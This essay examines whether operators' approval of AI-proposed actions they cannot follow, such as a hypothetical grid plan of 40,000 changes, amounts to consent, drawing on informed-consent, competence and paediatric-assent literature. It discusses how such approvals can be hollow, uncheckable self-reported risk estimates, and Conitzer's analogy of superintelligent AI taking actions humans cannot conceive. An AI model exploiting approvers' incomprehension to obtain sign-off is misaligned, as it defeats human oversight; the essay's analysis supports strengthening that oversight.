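# Human Approval of AI Actions That People Cannot Fully Understand: Consent, Assent and Legitimate Authorization

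## What consent, assent and approval mean

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it, such as cutting into their body, entering their house or driving off in their car. Medicine has a demanding standard for consent. In 1957 an American court ruled in *Salgo v. Stanford* that physicians must give patients the facts they need to make an intelligent decision, and the term "informed consent" came into wider use after that ruling, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004). The standard assumes that someone can explain the facts and that the patient can understand them. AI systems strain that assumption because they now propose actions for people to approve, and some of those actions are beyond the approver's understanding.

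An approval is the act of saying yes to a proposed action, whatever moral effect saying yes has. An authorization is an approval that makes an action permissible when it would otherwise wrong someone.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system that helps run a regional power grid asks the operators on duty to approve 40,000 coordinated changes to the grid's settings. No engineer can follow how the changes work together. The operators see a one-line summary, "this lowers the risk of blackouts", above two buttons, and they press yes.

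When the operators approve an action, the software stops waiting and a log records a name and a time. It is harder to say whether the operators have given anyone permission, and if so, whose rights that permission covers, since most of the people who would lose power after a mistake are not in the control room. It is also not obvious that responsibility for a mistake has moved from the company that built the system to the operators.

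The case is not very far-fetched for work with checkable answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Its November report is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Faisal's account of the report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a full working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that errors in the human timings could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way, but moved the doubling time by less than 10%. Models do less well on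 tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal notes some progress, as one recent model came out "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where a year earlier every model fell clearly below it. OpenAI's own figures are just as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. People at the company still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). So a grid plan could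 be too technical for any engineer to follow and still rest on a poor judgment about, say, which towns should lose power first.

### Consent as a power over one's own rights

Philosophers commonly treat consent as a power: the holder of a right can waive it, and the waiver changes what other people may do. *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (Bolinger, 2019) begins with the example of a mug. If the mug is yours, I may not take it. If you lend it to me, you change the boundary of your right, so I don't wrong you by taking it, even though nothing about me or the mug has changed. Lending me the mug also removes the reason bystanders would have had to help you recover it if I had stolen it.

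An action can be permissible without consent. I might be justified in grabbing your mug without asking if a life depended on it and the loss to you was slight. Bolinger therefore distinguishes permission based on consent from permissibility all things considered. Suppose the grid is minutes from collapse and the 40,000 changes are the only way to save it. Making them may then be right whether or not the operators agree, so their agreement would not be what makes it right.

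The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent, in its most important role in bioethics, as a "legitimacy requirement". On this account, outside emergencies and barring severe danger to others, a substantial intervention on a capable adult is impermissible without sufficiently informed and voluntary consent, even if physicians recommend it and it would help. If the same holds for AI, then showing that the changes reduced blackouts does not answer someone who complains that nobody entitled to authorize them had done so.

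Bolinger explains why people should have the power to consent by imagining a world without it, where surgery on Arnold is permissible only if he in fact stably and autonomously wants it. Arnold asks Beth to perform an operation that he does not strictly need but that would probably improve his life. Beth is willing, but people misjudge their own desires. If Arnold finds out halfway through that he did not want the operation, Beth has done him a serious wrong and may owe him compensation. A careful person in Beth's position would decline. Consent solves this problem by letting Arnold take on the risk of his own mistake, so it protects the person who receives it as well as serving the person who gives it. A company that designs the approval screen for its AI system is in Beth's position, and each approval it collects may reduce its own responsibility for what goes wrong.

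Theorists disagree about what consent consists of. Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander hold what Bolinger calls attitudinal accounts, on which a person consents by forming an intention or deciding that she has no complaint, and her words are only evidence that she has done so. Communicative accounts require an outward act, either as well as the mental one or instead of it. Bolinger argues that communicative behaviour must ordinarily be enough, because consent cannot coordinate people who can't tell whether anyone has given it. On the attitudinal view, a grid operator who presses yes out of habit, without deciding anything, gives no permission, although someone who relies on the click may escape blame. On Bolinger's view, the click could count as consent.

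The operators' approval could count as consent if nothing else were wrong with it. Bolinger sets aside consent from people who lack crucial information, act under coercion or have no authority to give the permission. The operators plainly lack crucial information, and their authority over everyone the grid serves is questionable. Bolinger also says that consent needs several features to work, including congruence between the permission one side gives and the permission the other receives. The operators agreed to a lower risk of blackouts, and it is not clear that this matches the permission the AI system acted on when it made 40,000 specific changes.

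### Two senses of informed consent

The best-known analysis of informed consent is *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, by the bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp (1986). They found that physicians, judges and regulators kept confusing two meanings of the term.

In the first sense, informed consent is an autonomous authorization. A patient or research subject gives it when they intentionally authorize a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and in substantial absence of control by others. The definition doesn't require disclosure, because a physician about to undergo a familiar procedure may already understand it without an explanation. It doesn't require shared deliberation either. Under this definition, where the proposal came from, and how, is "a matter of indifference", so a machine's having devised the plan does not by itself prevent consent.

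Authorizing is the central element of the definition, and Faden and Beauchamp distinguish it sharply from going along. In their example, John agrees to a treatment plan because the doctor has in effect ordered it. John submits, much as a child submits to a school principal's punishment without giving the principal permission for it. To authorize, a person has to use his or her own authority to give someone else the right to act. The authorizer then becomes at least partly responsible for what follows, provided that the other person acts without negligence. Someone who does not understand that saying yes has these effects has not given informed consent in the first sense, however well he or she understands the medical facts.

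In the second sense, which Faden and Beauchamp also call effective consent, informed consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. The rules may require a signature, a witness, a list of risks or a day's wait. They mostly regulate the person who seeks consent, because a hospital can monitor that person's conduct more easily than a patient's state of mind. When the process became an empty formality, health professionals called it "consenting the patient". In a survey that Faden and Beauchamp cite, 21% of respondents had no idea what informed consent meant, and one of the most popular explanations was that patients let the doctor do whatever the doctor thinks necessary or best.

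A person can consent in either of the two senses without consenting in the other. In one of Faden and Beauchamp's examples, nineteen-year-old Carol donates a kidney to her twin sister Martie after a car accident. She has expected such a day for years and talks it over with friends and the transplant team, so the decision is clearly her own. But the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is twenty-one, and her parents sue. Carol has authorized the operation in the first sense but not in the second. The reverse could happen under a North Carolina statute that treated a signed form as valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not. Consent could also be valid when the patient had been given no information at all, if a reasonable person would have agreed once informed.

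The grid request would easily pass a rule like North Carolina's, because any reasonable person understands "this lowers the risk of blackouts", even though nobody understands the 40,000 changes. A rule that tests only whether people can understand the disclosure will therefore certify approvals of actions that nobody can understand, and requests will pass more easily as AI systems get better at writing plain summaries. The operators' approval meets every requirement on the form, but like John's yes to his doctor, it may not amount to authorization.

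Faden and Beauchamp used autonomous authorization as the benchmark for judging institutional rules. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it yields more real authorizations, wrongly rejects fewer of them (Carol's case) and wrongly accepts fewer approvals that are not substantially autonomous. They also allowed that fairness to professionals, efficiency and patients' welfare could justify some departure from the benchmark, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to depart.

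Their account suggests one way the operators might give real authorization. A patient, they note, could autonomously authorize a physician to make all treatment decisions, understanding the arrangement without understanding each procedure. The operators might likewise authorize an AI system to adjust the grid within stated limits, knowing that they are handing over that job and will share responsibility for the results. They would be authorizing the delegation, not the 40,000 changes, and they would need to know a fair amount about the system they were trusting, which they could not learn from a line such as "this lowers the risk of blackouts".

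The approver's state of mind may also be the wrong thing to examine. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer proposed a fair transaction model instead. As Bolinger outlines it, a person may act on another's expression of consent if he or she has treated the other fairly and responds reasonably to what he or she reasonably takes to be consent. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) develops this into a direct challenge to the autonomous-authorization view, chiefly for clinical research. The model is appealing when operators cannot understand a proposal, because it shifts attention from what they understood to how the company behind the AI system treated them. But Bolinger calls the model a bare outline, and what it most needs is an account of fair treatment. Treating someone fairly when they cannot follow the proposal might require a great deal, perhaps including not asking for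 their approval at all.

Faden and Beauchamp reserved the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, while granting that people autonomously authorize appliance repairs and hire agents every day. The label matters little here. The difference between authorizing an action and merely going along with it also applies to decisions about a power grid.

### Who does what when the patient is a child

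Medicine already has a way to proceed when the person most affected cannot give informed consent. When that person is a child, the parent and child divide the role that an adult patient would fill alone. A clinician proposes a treatment or study, a parent permits or refuses it, and the child, if old enough, assents or dissents.

According to the Institute of Medicine, a parent who agrees on a child's behalf gives permission, and calling this "consent" or "proxy consent" is misleading because parents can give informed consent only for themselves. Assent is the child's own affirmative agreement, and dissent is the child's objection. The rules on when researchers and doctors must seek assent, and when they may override dissent, vary with the child's age and what is at stake.

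Spriggs (2023), in *Children and bioethics*, asks what parental permission and the child's assent each contribute to the justification for going ahead. Parental permission protects the child and checks the power of whoever is asking. Assent shows respect for the child as a person. It need not meet the standards of understanding that apply to an adult's consent, so nobody should rely on it to keep the child safe. Dissent requires even less understanding, if any, but carries substantial weight. For example, a small child who cannot assess a blood test can make it clear that she does not want the needle.

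Spriggs also distinguishes competence, the ability to make a particular decision, from the authority to make it. A fifteen-year-old may understand a treatment as well as any adult and still not have final authority over it. The grid operators are in the reverse position, because their employer has given them final authority over a decision they cannot assess.

The operators who approve an AI system's action do not fit neatly into any of these roles. They are like adult patients insofar as they decide on their own behalf, since their own liability and the lights in their own homes are at stake. But most of the rights at stake belong to other people, which makes the operators more like parents, who decide and leave someone else to live with the result. Parental permission, as Spriggs describes it, requires the same standard of disclosure as an adult's own consent, and a one-line summary falls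 far short of that standard. In what they understand, the operators are closest to the child, who says yes or no to a simple description while someone else finds out whether what it describes is safe.

Many engineers will find the comparison with a child insulting, and it does have limits. Competence varies from task to task, so an operator who cannot assess this request may be fully competent to assess the next one, or to run the grid by hand. A paediatrician can also expect a child's part in decisions to grow each year, whereas the tasks that AI systems can finish are lengthening every few months, and operators' grasp of them may well shrink. The most awkward difference is that a child's assent can rest on limited understanding because an adult who understands more has separately given permission. In the control room, only the operators give approval, so unless the utility, a regulator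 or some independent check takes on the parent's role, nobody is protecting the people who rely on the grid.

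## How much understanding consent requires

A grid operator who cannot follow 40,000 changes may still understand enough to authorize them. Nobody understands everything about what they agree to, and few surgical patients could explain how an anaesthetic works. To determine how much understanding is enough, bioethicists test whether people have the abilities a decision requires and ask which facts they must understand for their consent to be valid.

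### The abilities behind competence

*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) uses the case of a 75-year-old woman to examine how a physician should decide whether a patient's refusal of treatment is competent. The woman has diabetes and a gangrenous foot ulcer, and her surgeons recommend amputating below the knee. She refuses, saying that she has lived long enough and does not want to lose a leg before she dies. Her doctor of fifteen years has watched her grow more confused over the past year and now thinks she is depressed.

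Physicians in the United States usually test four abilities, which Appelbaum and Grisso set out in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). The patient must be able to express a choice and hold to it. She must understand the relevant information, so the physician asks her to describe in her own words her condition, the proposed treatment, and the risks and benefits of that treatment, the alternatives and no treatment. She must appreciate that this information applies to her, so a patient who could recite the facts about gangrene but denied having it would fail. She must also reason with the information by comparing the options and giving reasons for her choice. The physician judges how she decides, so an unwise choice does not count against her. If she passes, she may refuse the operation even though she is likely to die without it. Appelbaum would hold her to a fairly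 high standard because her life is at stake, and he defends this "sliding scale" against commentators who object to it.

Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) point out in *The ability to value* that competence is a yes-or-no status resting on abilities people have in different degrees. Someone therefore has to draw a line. Appelbaum argues that only patients at the very bottom of the range should count as incompetent. Even so, he cites a study of 302 acutely ill inpatients in which as many as 48% may have fallen below the line, and the staff treating them had noticed only about a quarter of those. Doctors judge competence poorly without help. When five physicians watched the same videotaped assessments, they agreed no more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.46 when researchers gave physicians specific legal standards to apply. Clinicians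 can also use the structured interview introduced in *The MacCAT-T* (1997), which takes about 20 minutes.

The grid operators would do badly in such an interview. They can express a choice and repeat that the changes lower the risk of blackouts. But if asked why they believed that, they could only answer that the system had told them so. They also could not explain why this plan was better than the alternatives, because the screen did not show them any.

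Yet it would be odd to call them incompetent. Appelbaum's examiner has to make sure that the patient has received the relevant information before testing competence, and the operators never received it. The low threshold also depends on most adults being able to manage the decision in question. When no engineer can follow a plan, a person's failure to follow it is very weak evidence of incompetence. And the sliding scale requires the most understanding where the stakes are highest, which for a power grid may well be where the plans are hardest to follow.

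Harcarik and colleagues add a fifth ability, the ability to value, because a severely depressed patient may understand, appreciate, reason and state a choice, and still not care at all whether he lives or dies. The ability to value involves having values, being able to draw on them, reasoning with them and acting on the result. The operators have this ability in full. They can judge whether a hospital should keep its power ahead of a shopping centre, however little they know about voltage settings, but only if someone tells them that the plan makes that choice.

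### What must be told and what must be understood

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual view, on which consent is sufficiently informed when a competent person has received full disclosure, understands all of it and agrees voluntarily on that basis. Bromwich (2014) points out that research participants often misunderstand what they are told, so on this view many trials that seem unobjectionable are unethical. One response is to accept this conclusion and ask more of doctors. Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that the law should put less weight on technical disclosure and should make physicians responsible for ensuring that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives.

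Another response is to separate what the doctor must say from what the patient must understand. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, sorts positions by what they require of each. Faden and Beauchamp require the patient to understand, but the information can come from any source. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill require the doctor to disclose and the patient to understand the same facts, because they see consent as communication, which fails if one side does not understand what the other must convey. Others require full disclosure but very little understanding.

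Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, defend the last position. A person has to understand that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. In their main case, Miguel has advanced lung cancer and joins an early trial of an experimental vaccine. His oncologist explains the risks and gives him time for questions. When she asks after the first injection whether the risks worry him, he is surprised to hear that there are any, because he assumed the vaccine must be safe since she is a doctor. Millum and Bromwich argue that this mistake does not by itself invalidate his consent, because he knew what he was letting her do to his body.

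Millum and Bromwich compare two versions of the case to explain why Dr Llewellyn still had to tell Miguel about the risks. If the vaccine has a risk that nobody knows about, his consent is valid, since otherwise nobody could ever consent to an experimental drug. If she knows of the risk and keeps it from him, his consent is invalid. Miguel is equally ignorant in both versions, so his ignorance can't explain the difference. They argue that his consent is invalid in the second version because she used her knowledge to control his decision. By the same reasoning, if the company behind the grid system knows which towns would lose power first and leaves them off the screen, it cannot rely on an approval obtained that way.

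This account is stricter than it sounds, because it still requires people to know what they are consenting to. In another of their cases, a doctor asks Vincent whether she may insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He agrees, imagining an ordinary hypodermic, but she means a much larger gun needle. If he took her to mean any medical needle, his consent covers the gun needle, even if it surprises him. If he took her to mean a hypodermic, they have failed to communicate and he has not validly consented to either needle. The same could be true of the operators. If they take "changes to the grid's settings" to mean the adjustments they make every day, but some of the 40,000 changes disable equipment that protects the lines from overload, they have not authorized the plan, even on this undemanding account.

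Dougherty thinks the account still requires too little for valid consent. He imagines a refugee trapped in a shelter partly destroyed by mortar fire, and a medic who does not speak the refugee's language. The medic can pull the refugee out, with a 50% risk of paralysis. The medic could also wait for engineers, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee, or prop it up with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot. The medic can convey only the first option through gestures, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has explained as much as anyone could, and the refugee knows what the medic is about to do. But Dougherty denies that this is valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. The medic must instead do whatever is best for the refugee, although a thumbs-down might have made moving the refugee harder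 to justify.

Dougherty concludes that to consent, people must understand the major risks and benefits and the alternatives, even when nobody can explain them. Someone who has tried and failed to understand a less important fact can accept the risk of not understanding it. For example, a patient who cannot understand what an operation's side effects are may still be able to consent if they know that the effects are likely and minor.

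Dougherty's position seems the most plausible of these for AI approvals, partly because under it, what the person relying on the consent knows also matters. If I know that you agreed only because you were badly placed to decide, I can't use your agreement to justify what I do to you. A company that sells a system whose plans no engineer can follow knows that the people approving those plans won't understand them. Unless it gives them the major risks and alternatives in some other form, it has little right to rely on their approval.

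### What adults understand after consenting

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of people who had agreed to trial participation. In 34 of the groups, people had agreed on a child's behalf.

| What the studies tested | Share who understood (Tam and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
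| That they were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| That taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Availability of other treatment after withdrawing | 64.1% |
| That the trial compared treatments | 62.9% |
| That success was uncertain | 62.4% |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% |
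| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomization (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for placebo runs from 38% to 68%. Some estimates are probably too high, because participants did worse on several items when they had to answer in their own words instead of picking from a list. Others may be too low, because some researchers tested people years after they had agreed, and people tested later were less likely to be able to name a risk. Tam and colleagues found no improvement in understanding over thirty years. They suggest that people may have reached a ceiling, that trials may have become more complicated, or that researchers may not have tried hard enough. They also say their analysis may have been too weak to detect a change.

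There is less new evidence than there appears to be. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies and concluded that only a small minority of patients understood placebos, randomization and risks. But Tam and colleagues had already reviewed 12 of the 14, and two figures that the later review reports as its own results match Tam's exactly. In the later review's table, understanding of randomization also ranges from 10% in one study to 96% in another. One of the two new studies found that, among 50 American cancer patients, 90% knew that they could withdraw, but only 20% understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks. In the other, from Italy, patients could look up the answers in the consent form, but their understanding of the benefits still varied from about 35% to 97%, depending on whether they found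 the right passage.

People are also poor judges of what they have understood. In an older study from Argentina, 51.4% of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% tested at that level. So an operator's assurance that a plan makes sense is weak evidence that the operator understands it.

These figures don't justify treating ordinary informed consent as no better than a child's assent, or excusing AI approvals from a standard that medicine itself misses. The studies measured what people understood, but competence is the ability to understand. Most adults who don't understand randomization could learn, and Tam and colleagues cite evidence that better forms and longer conversations help. An adult who skips the information sheet has also made a choice. Dougherty compares this to ticking the box under terms and conditions of reasonable length, and holds that people who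 do so take responsibility for their own ignorance. A child usually has no authority to take on that responsibility. What adults understand best is that they are in a study and may leave it, which is close to the minimum that Millum and Bromwich require.

The sceptic is right about some people, though. Around a quarter of participants did not know they could withdraw, so their consent may have been no better than assent. It may have been worse in one respect, because a child's assent comes with a parent's permission.

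This offers little reassurance to the grid operators, because they can ask only the system that proposed the plan to explain it. A trial participant who is confused about randomization can ask an investigator who understands it.

### Ignorance that nobody can remove

Asking more questions cannot remove some kinds of ignorance. In 1989 Dodds and Jones argued that a woman cannot give fully informed consent to surrogacy, because she cannot know before the pregnancy how she will feel about giving up the child. The philosopher L. A. Paul later described a wider class of "transformative" experiences, which teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and may also change what they care about. Jacobs has applied the idea to therapy with psychedelic drugs. According to this argument, if patients cannot know what the outcome will be worth to them, they cannot adequately understand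 the treatment, so they cannot give informed consent to it.

*Autonomy Under Ignorance* (Fyfe and Lanphier, 2025) discusses Daniel Villiger's argument against this conclusion. Villiger relies partly on evidence from people who feel that a healthy limb does not belong to them and want surgeons to remove it. Many rehearse by tying up a leg and using crutches, and in a study of 21 people who had an amputation, the result largely matched their hopes. Villiger takes this as a sign that they had understood it well enough. He puts less weight on low rates of regret, because a treatment might change people so that they come to approve of it.

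Villiger's more important argument is that a patient who knows a treatment may change her in ways nobody can describe has understood a material fact about it, and can decide to accept that risk. Withholding every such treatment for lack of informed consent would deny patients the choices that the consent requirement is meant to protect. Villiger therefore asks doctors to discuss openly what nobody knows about the treatment, and holds that the patient can then consent.

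Villiger's conclusion seems right for the treatments he has in mind, but one step in his argument is weak. He reasons that the patient's consent is valid because doctors cannot have a duty to disclose what nobody knows. But Dougherty's medic neglected no duty either, and the refugee's thumbs-up still fell short of valid consent. Villiger's patient can consent because she knows there is something she doesn't know, and she can often find out how the treatment went for other people. An operator who reads only "this lowers the risk of blackouts" has neither advantage.

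Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that ignorance and false belief can undermine a person's consent without making the decision any less autonomous, because consent requires the person to know more. He therefore disagrees with Faden and Beauchamp, who make substantial understanding a condition of autonomous authorization itself. On Taylor's view, a control room operator may press yes after careful thought and under no pressure, so that the decision is entirely the operator's own, and still not have consented because they knew too little about what they were approving. A company that proves nobody pressured its operators has therefore not yet proved that they consented.

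### Three failures of understanding

Suppose the grid plan goes ahead and two towns lose power. There are at least three reasons the operators might not have understood what they approved, and the remedies differ.

Perhaps the people approving the action were not told which towns would lose power first. The system had worked this out, but the summary omitted it. Better disclosure would fix that omission.

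Perhaps the operators could not follow the reasoning. All 40,000 changes were on the screen and every term was familiar, but no one could keep track of how the changes interacted. Disclosing more would not help here and might bury the facts that matter. The operators could still say what they wanted from the plan and tell afterwards whether they had got it.

In the worst case, people would lack the concepts to describe the outcome. No human can give an example of an option that humans could not conceive of, so Conitzer uses an analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve their interests, and he writes the humans' memoirs. In one memoir, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants would object if they understood, but they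 cannot grasp what an anteater farm is. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognize. When a fungus spreads, they can steer infected ants away from the others but cannot use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In a later memoir, the humans no longer try to ask the ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they could comprehend what humans do, and concludes that some of them should travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what the ants would want, since ants that could understand the question would be very different creatures.

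Conitzer is writing about how to direct a superintelligent AI, one far more intelligent than us across the board, but the memoirs also bear on approval. If people let AI systems take only actions that people can recognize, they may go without the equivalent of the antifungal. But approving things they have no concepts for may lead to the equivalent of the anteater farms, even if the proposer is completely honest.

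He limits the analogy. He thinks people may be able to learn, with effort and help, much of what an AI system works out, though he doubts they could learn all of it. He also thinks AI that is vastly better than people at some things but worse at others could be dangerous well before superintelligence arrives. The grid system is of this more limited kind. Its operators can describe everything they care about in the outcome, because blackouts, towns and hospitals are ordinary concepts, but they cannot follow how the plan produces that outcome.

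### Ignorance of means, ends and risks

Suppose the company rewrites the request to tell the operators what the plan and its alternatives would do. The plan would cut the yearly chance of a regional blackout from 4% to 1%. If supply ran short, two named towns would lose power first, and the hospital in one of them would have to run on generators. The changes themselves would have a 1-in-500 chance of causing an outage of several hours. The engineers' own plan would cut the yearly chance of a blackout to 2% and treat all towns alike, and doing nothing would leave that chance at 4%.

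The operators still cannot follow how the 40,000 changes work together, but they now know what the plan would achieve, who would be worse off, roughly how likely it is to go wrong and what they could do instead. They are much like a patient who knows what a drug does and how often it harms people, but not how it works. They could answer most of Appelbaum's questions and use their values to decide, perhaps choosing the engineers' plan because it is fairer to the two towns. People can authorize a plan without understanding how it works. With the one-line summary, the operators did not know its aims or risks either, and could not have said what they were accepting or on whose behalf.

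Means and ends are sometimes hard to separate. Suppose one of the changes cuts the power to a dialysis clinic for ten minutes. The patients would consider that an injury, even though an engineer might call it a means. The screen should show any step that would itself wrong someone, for the same reason that Vincent needed to know what kind of needle the doctor planned to use.

The source of the figures is a harder problem. Patients can know how risky a drug is without understanding how it works, because thousands of other people have taken it, but nobody has ever run this grid plan. If the 1-in-500 estimate comes from the system that proposed the plan, by reasoning that no one can follow, then operators who don't understand how the plan works don't know its risks either, because they cannot tell whether the estimate is right. A separate team's simulations, a trial on a small part of the grid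 or the system's record on similar plans could give them reason to believe it. Without such evidence, the detailed screen would leave them hardly better informed than the one-line summary did, though probably more confident.

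## How children's assent works in medicine and research

A seven-year-old with leukaemia cannot understand chemotherapy well enough to consent to it, even with a patient explanation. Her parents can permit the treatment and her doctors will go ahead, but they should still tell her what will happen and ask whether she agrees. Paediatricians and regulators have argued for about fifty years over how to ask and what to do if the child says no. Their answers are relevant to AI approvals because they draw on long experience of seeking agreement from people who understand only part of a proposal.

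### From research to ordinary care

Assent began as a rule for research. Until the early 1970s, people thought it acceptable to enrol children only in trials that might treat them, according to *A Framework for Evaluating a Minor's Involvement in Medical Decision Making* (Snyder and Nelson, 2018). Some argued that a parent's agreement was enough for such trials, because a child who could choose would choose life and health.

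That argument fails when a study cannot help the child. A healthy eight-year-old gains nothing by giving blood for research, so nobody can assume that she would choose it out of self-preservation. The paediatrician William Bartholome wrote that no child should take part in such research "unless serious effort was made to obtain his/her consent". He wrote this in an essay for the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which reported on research with children in September 1977.

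Bartholome used the word "consent" in that sentence, but federal officials chose "assent". The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978), which proposed regulations based on the Commission's recommendations, required researchers to provide for obtaining the child's "assent", and the final rules of 1983 kept the term.

Bartholome also wanted doctors to seek children's agreement in ordinary care. He gave the American Academy of Pediatrics a first draft of a statement in 1985, and the Academy published the statement in 1995 as *Informed Consent, Parental Permission, and Assent in Pediatric Practice*. According to the statement, informed consent has "only limited direct application" in paediatrics because only patients with both the ability and the legal power to decide can give it. For other patients, parents give informed permission and the child assents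 when appropriate.

In the Academy's examples, doctors need only the parents' permission to immunize a baby. They should also seek the child's assent before drawing blood from a nine-year-old for a test or operating on a twelve-year-old's malformed ear. A fifteen-year-old who needs months of antibiotics for severe acne should usually give informed consent, though the law in some places may also require a parent's permission.

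The Academy revised the statement in 2016 but kept its overall approach. Healio (2016) quotes the new version as affirming that patients "should provide assent to care whenever reasonable", the same wording as in 1995. Snyder and Nelson found that the revision lists the same elements and discusses each more fully. The accompanying technical report, *Informed Consent in Decision-Making in Pediatric Practice* (2016), describes how a child's opinion can count for more as the child matures.

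### Four elements and a back brace

Weisleder (2020), in *Helping Them Decide*, credits Bartholome with four elements of valid assent, and the Academy's list is nearly identical. The child should understand her condition as well as someone her age can. Someone should tell her what the treatment will involve. A clinician should assess how well she understands the situation and what is influencing her answer. Then the clinician should ask whether she is willing to accept the treatment.

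One of the Academy's examples is an orthopaedic device for an eleven-year-old with scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. Suppose Ines is such a patient, and her surgeon recommends a rigid brace that she would wear most of the day and night until she stops growing. Her parents have given permission.

For the first element, Ines needs to know that her spine is bending and may bend further as she grows, even though it doesn't hurt now. She does not need to know how surgeons measure the curve.

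For the second, the surgeon tells Ines what wearing the brace will be like. It is a stiff shell that goes under her clothes. It will be hot in summer and sometimes make her sore, but she can take it off to swim. For informed consent, the Academy says the patient should also hear how likely the treatment is to succeed and what the alternatives are. A good surgeon would probably tell Ines some of that too, but her assent does not depend on it. Her parents have to weigh the brace against the other options.

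The third element requires the surgeon to find out what Ines has understood and why she is answering as she is. The Academy mentions "inappropriate pressure" to accept. If Ines keeps glancing at her father before she speaks, the surgeon might ask to talk to her alone. There is some evidence that this helps. In a study that Weisleder describes, Annett and colleagues randomly assigned 64 parent-child pairs to hear about an asthma trial either together or separately. The children who heard without their parents asked more questions and remembered more.

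Finally, the surgeon asks whether Ines is willing to wear the brace. Suppose she says no, because she starts at a new school next month and doesn't want to be known as the girl in the brace. Knowing this, the surgeon might suggest wearing it only at night for the first term, or introduce her to an older girl who has finished treatment. The American Academy of Pediatrics asks doctors to respect a refusal that gives a child time to understand her situation or come to terms with her fears. Respecting Ines's refusal is also practical, because she can take the brace off whenever nobody is watching.

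These elements of assent require conversation, and the Academy explicitly did not want hospitals to replace it with "assent forms". They also depend on the child wanting to take part. Snyder and Nelson describe Mary, a dying girl who preferred not to hear her diagnosis and left the decisions to her parents, and consider her choice perfectly acceptable. The elements are a sensible account of how to treat a child, but Weisleder notes that little empirical evidence supports them.

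The grid operators' approval falls short of this standard too. They know far more about power grids than Ines knows about spines, so they arguably meet the first element. But they cannot tell from the line "this lowers the risk of blackouts" what to expect when the changes take effect, and nobody checks what they have understood or whether a shift manager is hurrying them. With the two buttons, they can only indicate whether they are willing. It would therefore be an overstatement to call their approval assent, unless the company also did what a paediatrician does before asking.

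### Why silence does not count

For research that the US health department conducts or funds, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (1983) define assent as "a child's affirmative agreement to participate in research" and do not count "mere failure to object" as assent.

The regulation gives no reason, but Weisleder's account of how children behave provides several. Young children may not know that they are allowed to refuse. They like to please adults, and may put up with some distress to avoid upsetting their parents or disappointing a researcher who is also their doctor. In some societies, adults do not expect children, especially girls, to question them. A child who stays quiet while a researcher prepares the needle may be willing, frightened, or unaware that she has a choice. The rule requires the researcher to get an answer because silence does not show which of these is true.

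A software company might instead display a notice that the 40,000 changes will go ahead in ten minutes unless someone objects. An operator busy with a fault elsewhere would then have "approved" the plan by not looking at it. Giving people a chance to object can be worthwhile, but by the standard for research with children, the log should record that nobody objected, not that someone approved.

### When researchers may go ahead without assent

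The Code of Federal Regulations requires adequate provision for children's assent and parents' permission even in research with no more than minimal risk (*Research not involving greater than minimal risk*). Under another section, *Requirements for permission by parents or guardians and for assent by children* (2020), an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on human subjects, judges whether the children are capable of assenting. The board considers their ages, maturity and psychological state, and may decide for a whole study at once or child by child.

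The board can waive assent on any of three grounds. The children may be too limited in capability for researchers to reasonably consult them, as with babies. The study may offer a prospect of direct benefit that is important to the child's health and available only in the research. Or the study may meet the conditions under which the rules would let researchers proceed without an adult's consent.

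Direct benefit can justify overriding a child's objection only when the benefit is unavailable outside the research. Suppose a trial offers a promising drug to children with a rare cancer. If a child can get the drug only by joining, the board may let her parents enrol her even though she objects. If a hospital could prescribe the same drug outside the trial, this exception would not apply.

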